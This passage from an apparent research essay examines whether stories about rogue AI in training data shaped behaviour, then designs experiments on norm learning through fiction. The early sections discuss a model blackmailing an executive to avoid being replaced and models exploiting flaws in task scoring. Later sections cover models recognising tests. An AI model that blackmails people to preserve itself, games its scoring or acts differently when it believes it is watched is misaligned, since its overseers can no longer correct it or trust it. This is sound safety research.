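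A character's personality may influence a model more than whether the character is human or a machine. The assistant adopted the habits of dismissive characters much less often than those of helpful ones, so a hostile killer robot would probably have little influence. HAL could have more, because it is courteous, knowledgeable and helpful to the crew until it decides to kill them.

### A test that reads like the first act

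The blackmail scenario looks like a plot. A real inbox would be full of messages that lead nowhere, but in a story, a secret the writer reveals early, such as the executive's affair, is there for somebody to use later. This resemblance and the model's worse behavior when the AI wasn't called Claude both fit Kutasov and colleagues' view that the model was continuing a drama. But it still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so continuing a drama can't be the whole explanation.

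In Anthropic's *agentic misalignment*, the original blackmail research, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested and more when it stated that the situation was real. This seems to be evidence against the idea that Claude blackmailed people only because it took the scenario for make-believe, since one would then expect the opposite.

The two findings are compatible, though. A character in a thriller also believes the danger is real, so the statement could be part of the performance. And a model that recognises a test may behave well because it has learned that tests reward good behaviour. But the finding rules out the view that models misbehave only when they recognise that nothing is at stake.

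*Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* suggests that a model learns the plot of the disloyal machine from fiction and then applies it to situations it takes to be real. On this view, fiction could cause real misconduct even in a model that never confuses fiction with reality.

The post proposes a test with four versions of one scenario, in which an AI learns that a newer model will replace it. Each version describes the scenario in either dramatic or mundane language, and asks the model either to write a science fiction story or to predict realistically what would happen. One would expect rebellion in the stories. If dramatic language also led to more rebellion in the realistic predictions, that would suggest that a convention of fiction was shaping the model's expectations about real life. The post reports no results and acknowledges that the test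 would be inconclusive. The test also measures what a model predicts an AI would do, which may differ from how the model itself would act.

### Does the cure reveal the cause?

Critics objected that Anthropic couldn't conclude that stories about bad AI had caused blackmail just because training on stories about good AI reduced it. The good stories might have taught the model what its developers wanted, regardless of what had caused the blackmail. Critics also pointed out that one of Anthropic's most effective remedies, training on advice to users with dilemmas, didn't involve stories.

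The model could also plausibly have learned blackmail from stories about people, such as one in which an employee threatens the boss to avoid being fired. Or it could have worked out the strategy by reasoning, as the model with the goal of serving American interests seems to have done. Anyone who can plan could follow that reasoning without having seen a film about robots.

Defenders of Anthropic's account replied that advice could be the best remedy even if fiction was the cause, just as enough good training might overcome bad habits from any source. They also argued that the experiments with good stories are relevant to the cause, because the stories changed what the model had learned before post-training and the change still showed after ordinary chat training. This makes it more plausible that earlier text, including stories about bad AI, also had effects that chat training failed to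 remove.

The reply supports the claim that pretraining has a lasting influence on how an assistant behaves, which few of the critics denied, but it doesn't show that stories about rebellious AI were the part of pretraining that mattered. To show that, researchers would have to remove only those stories from one model's training data and only the stories about human blackmailers and schemers from another's, then give both models the same later training and tests. The filtering in *Alignment Pretraining* was too broad for this comparison.

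AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that the effect is real but doubts it matters much in practice. The group says the effect usually appears only when the relevant text is extremely prominent in the training data and little later training corrects it. In one experiment it discusses, models picked up a tendency to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored. Some of this tendency remained after training that taught only the format of answers, but it fell steeply after every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour.

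Both the group and the company have an interest in the answer, since the group publishes scenarios about how AI could go wrong and the company is explaining why its model blackmailed people. The group's argument is also weaker for the case in dispute, because Claude's safety training had hardly covered work with tools such as email, and a lack of corrective training is one of the conditions under which the group expects the effect to appear.

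The influence of these stories could also grow. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who worries that the problem may become much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AI. Today's assistant can draw on many descriptions of helpful professionals, but superhuman machines appear mostly in fiction, where they are much less friendly. A model that saw itself as one would therefore have worse examples to follow.

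None of this gives novelists much reason to stop writing such stories. AI Futures Project says anything it writes adds very little to the thousands that already exist. Developers, however, choose the training data and can add better examples to it.

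## How can absorption of a norm be tested?

Researchers can only tell whether stories taught a model a norm if the model didn't already follow it. Nearly every model has already learned that people should return what they borrow, so one that returns a colleague's computer after training on the tale of the rusty axe may have learned nothing from the tale. Baines and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a port with its own rules and terms.

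The same approach would work with stories set on an invented island, Sarrow, where a loan covers a single use. Someone who borrows a ladder to clear the gutters has to ask again before painting the shutters, even if the ladder is still leaning against the house. Islanders soon stop lending to people who don't ask. It would be just as plausible for a loan to last until the owner wants the thing back, and for asking again to be an insult. A model couldn't learn from pretraining which rule Sarrow has, although a cautious model might ask again out of ordinary politeness.

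The drawback of an invented norm is that no other text supports it, which probably makes it harder to learn than a norm that thousands of real stories share. A failure on Sarrow therefore wouldn't prove that stories can't teach ordinary norms.

### One test for each level

To test recognition, a researcher could give the model a new story in which Ines borrows Tomas's ladder to clean the gutters and then also uses it to paint the shutters. The story stops before Tomas finds out, and the model has to predict how he will react. In a matching version, Ines asks him before she starts painting. A model that has learned the norm should predict that he will mind only if she didn't ask. If the story included his reaction, the model could infer the rule from it, and the test would measure reading comprehension rather than earlier training. Even with his reaction left out, the test can't show whether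 the model has learned a general rule or only that islanders object when ladders are used this way.

To test whether the model can state the norm, the researcher asks it what people on Sarrow expect of borrowers, with no story in the prompt. People should grade the answers, because a good answer can share hardly any words with the reference answer. When Marcuzzo and colleagues had annotators rate the morals that three models wrote for fables, the ratings correlated only weakly (0.28 to 0.35) with a program's scores for similarity to the original moral. But a model that answers correctly may only be reciting the norm, as the charter-trained models did when they endorsed their rules and broke them.

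A test of the model's judgement needs pairs of cases that differ in one detail and look nothing like the stories. For example, a student on Sarrow borrows a friend's library login to download one article, then uses it to download another. In one version the student asks the friend before the second download, and in the other the student doesn't. Testers should ask the model separately whether this is right and whether people do it, as in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, because stories could teach either. This test doesn't measure what the model would choose for itself. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that models put personal preference first in 32.6% of answers about what they would choose themselves, but in only 15.3% of answers about what is socially appropriate. The gap was much smaller in people.

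To test conduct, the researcher has the model work as a software agent at a firm on Sarrow. A colleague lends it a computer for one job, and then a second job arrives that would go faster on the same machine. Nobody mentions loans, and the researcher records whether the agent asks permission again. Asking the model what it would do can't replace this test, because stated preferences often differ from behaviour (*Mind the Gap*, 2026).

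This test shows what the agent did but not why. To help find the reason, the researcher can move the firm to another country, where an agent that still asks every time probably has a general habit. The researcher can also add a message mentioning that people in this office stopped asking long ago and nobody minds. An agent following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense should then stop asking too.

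### What to compare the stories with

A model trained on the Sarrow stories may behave differently for reasons that have nothing to do with the norm. The researcher therefore trains other copies of the same model on different text:

| Comparison text | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Neutral stories of equal length, set on Sarrow | Any fiction, or any further training, has this effect |
| Stories that teach the opposite norm | Reading a lot about loans makes a model more careful with them |
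| Plain descriptions of the rule, with equal tokens | The model needs only the information, not a story |

Neutral stories are essential as a baseline because training can shift a model's answers in unintended directions, as the evenly balanced debate stories in *Story Imprinting* did. Without that baseline, nearly all of GPT-4.1's shift towards the future-focused charity would have seemed to come from the elite universities.

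The stories for the opposite norm should differ from the others as little as possible. *Story Imprinting* generated the dialogue first and added the narration separately, so the narration could change while every character said the same things. In both sets of stories about Sarrow, Ines could use the ladder twice without asking. Her neighbours would resent it in one set and be glad she didn't pester them in the other. If the two trained models then behave differently, the neighbours' reactions must be responsible. If both models ask less often than the one trained on neutral stories, they have probably copied Ines and learned little from the neighbours' reactions, which is the worry about cautionary tales.

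The test cases also need to come from a different genre from the training stories. A model trained on thousands of stories might handle a new story correctly by continuing it in the usual way, even if nothing carries over to its work as an assistant. In the chat tests of *Story Imprinting*, a model occasionally answered the cue with narrative prose instead of a reply, and the researchers excluded those answers. Excluding them is reasonable, but researchers should check that each model loses about the same number of answers, since otherwise the remaining ones aren't comparable.

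### Errors that can pass for results

An invented norm rules out memorised fables from the start. For a real norm, the researcher would have to write new stories.

Some models tend to choose whichever answer comes first or carries a particular letter. Researchers usually ask every question with the answers in both orders to correct for this. This prevents the bias from creating a false effect, although the bias can still hide a real one.

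Judge models, which researchers use to grade answers, introduce subtler errors. Even when a judge's error rates are constant, they shrink the measured difference between a model before and after a change. Suppose a judge catches 90% of breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 10% of good replies. True breach rates of 30% and 20% would be measured as 34% and 26%, so a difference of 10 points would become 8. The judge's biases therefore cancel only partly, although Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that they cancel unless the change falls within the judge's blind spots.

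A judge that treats the two models differently is worse. If the norm stories make a model's replies warmer, and the judge scores warm replies too highly, the scores will show an improvement where there is none. Judges' scores also depend on the wording of their instructions and the order of the answers, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). Most published error bars don't include this variation. In the safety and ideology tests of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), standard errors that left out the choice of judge and its instructions were 53% to 70% too small. In the borrowed computer example, a researcher can avoid the problem by having a simple program check the log for a second request.

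The agent may also realise that the colleague and the computer aren't real. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best. The study measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently when they do. Kaplan looked for such a difference and found much the same results on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. A researcher could check the Sarrow scenarios in the same way, by having the model rate how staged each one seems. If the agent asks again only in the most obviously staged ones, the stories may have taught it what testers want.

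A model's reasoning can hide the effects of training. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour and readings of its internal state both got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also seemed to hide some of the change. A norm learned from stories might show up only with reasoning on or only with it off, so researchers should test both.

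### How firmly does the model hold the norm?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model believes a false claim that researchers have implanted or only repeats it. They propose three criteria for what they call belief depth: the model uses the claim in related contexts, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents its existing knowledge. They implanted 24 claims by three methods: instructions in the prompt, direct edits to the weights, and training on synthetic documents.

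One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model would use this claim, the researchers asked it for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and documents both influenced these answers, while direct editing mostly failed.

Only training on documents produced beliefs that held up when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue with it for four turns. Document-trained models usually kept to their claims unless the claims were absurd, while prompted models often gave way. Extra reasoning made almost no difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by training models to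 accept whatever facts their prompt lists. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the beliefs still gave way under repeated objections. A bedtime story in a prompt probably has a similarly shallow effect.

The internal evidence was less clear. An ordinary truth probe classified claims implanted by prompts or documents as true, except for the most absurd ones. Prompted models abandoned those same claims in a debate, so passing this probe is weak evidence that a model firmly believes a claim. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's pretraining.

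Slocum and colleagues tested only facts, and they list normative beliefs as an open question. *Social Priors* (2026) comes somewhat closer to testing norms because it uses synthetic documents to change a model's beliefs about its users, and beliefs about other people are part of what makes a rule a social norm.

The easiest criterion to adapt is whether the model uses the norm in related contexts. The researcher could ask the model to write booking software for a tool library on Sarrow and check whether the software requires a new request for each use. The researcher could also ask the model how many messages a lender there receives in a year.

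Testing resistance to challenge takes more care, because a social norm should give way to some objections. If a user says that asking again is a waste of time, the model should keep following the rule. A model that gives way to every objection has learned very little. But if the user shows that islanders have dropped the rule and no longer care about it, the model should stop following it too. If it never gives way, it has learned something more like a moral rule.

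### Looking inside the model

The natural test of internal representation is to check whether the model represents using a borrowed ladder a second time without asking in the same way as familiar breaches, such as never returning it. However, researchers could mistake a general representation of good and bad for a representation of the norm.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested whether the parts of a model that seem to handle morality are specific to it. They gave 14 open models pairs of short phrases, one better than the other by some standard. Sometimes the standard was moral, as with comforting or mocking a crying child, and sometimes it was manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. They studied attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and features, which are patterns that a separate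 program extracts from a model's internal state. The heads that most affected moral verdicts mattered just as much for the other standards when the prompt included the word "morally", and slightly more for the other standards than for morality when it didn't. The features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally".

A test should compare sentences of the same form. "Ines used the ladder again without asking" breaks the norm, while "Ines used the ladder again without checking the rungs" is only unwise. An internal signal for the norm should separate the two. The models may well have such a signal, because they could tell the standards apart when asked. They agreed with human annotators 81% to 92% of the time about which standard a phrase concerned.

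Researchers can also look for the parts of a model that deal with stories. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, searched three models for heads, neurons and features that become more active the more story-like a passage is. They identified these parts using passages rated by a language model, then checked them on 394 passages rated by people. Switching off the features made narrative text harder to predict, with much less effect on other text, and made the models' own writing less story-like. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama 3.1 8B normally described a rider who swerved and fell. Without the features most closely tied to characters, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and began to give instructions.

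The same features seem to help with understanding stories. Switching them off lowered scores for choosing the right ending to a short English story by 9.1 points in Gemma 2 2B and 6.4 in Llama, compared with switching off the same number of random features. Scores on science questions showed no similar drop. However, results on tests of made-up facts were mixed, and many of the features seem to respond to punctuation and sentence endings. The comparison is also imperfect because the random features came from different layers and may have been less active to begin with.

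Liu and colleagues found features that track how story-like a text is, not which norms it contains. A researcher could still use their method on Sarrow by switching off the story features while the trained agent decides whether to ask for the computer again. If the agent keeps asking, the norm no longer depends on those features. If it stops, the result is harder to interpret, because switching off so many features makes a model worse at writing in general.

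### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains one model on neutral Sarrow stories and another on stories that teach the rule about loans, then tests each as an agent in 400 scenarios. In this invented example, the first model breaks the rule 120 times (30%) and the second 80 times (20%). The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 400) ≈ 0.030

The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 4 to 16 points, or 1.96 standard errors either side. Since the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the 400 scenarios.

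Both models faced the same scenarios, so the researcher can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing them scenario by scenario, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. If both models breached the norm in 60 of the scenarios, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14 points. But the interval widens if the scenarios aren't independent. Kaplan writes six versions of each question and counts them as one, because a model tends to answer them alike. If the 400 scenarios were 100 situations in four wordings each, and the wording never changed the outcome, the original interval would run from about −2 to 22 points. Kaplan also samples the same model twice as a check, since any difference between the samples must be noise.

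So far, the calculation shows only that these two trained models differ, not that the stories caused the difference. Training again on the same stories in a different random order would also produce a somewhat different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times on the same Greek examples and changed only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and some of the starting weights. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points on a test with a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way. That spread was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the training data.

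If breach rates on Sarrow varied that much between runs (a standard deviation of 4.4 points), the interval for one run of each model would be about −4 to 24. Using 4,000 scenarios instead of 400 would narrow it only to about −2 to 22. The researcher needs more training runs, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for how many:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the true difference, and n is the number of runs per set of stories needed for a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes five runs per set, and detecting one of 5 points takes 17. These figures are rough, because three runs on a Greek test are a poor basis for estimating how much an agent's conduct would vary.

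Many studies lack the resources to repeat each training run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of model and training data with one run each, and acknowledges that its error bars leave out the variation between runs. *Story Imprinting* used four runs for most of its main comparisons, but training on a few thousand short stories takes less compute than training a model from scratch.
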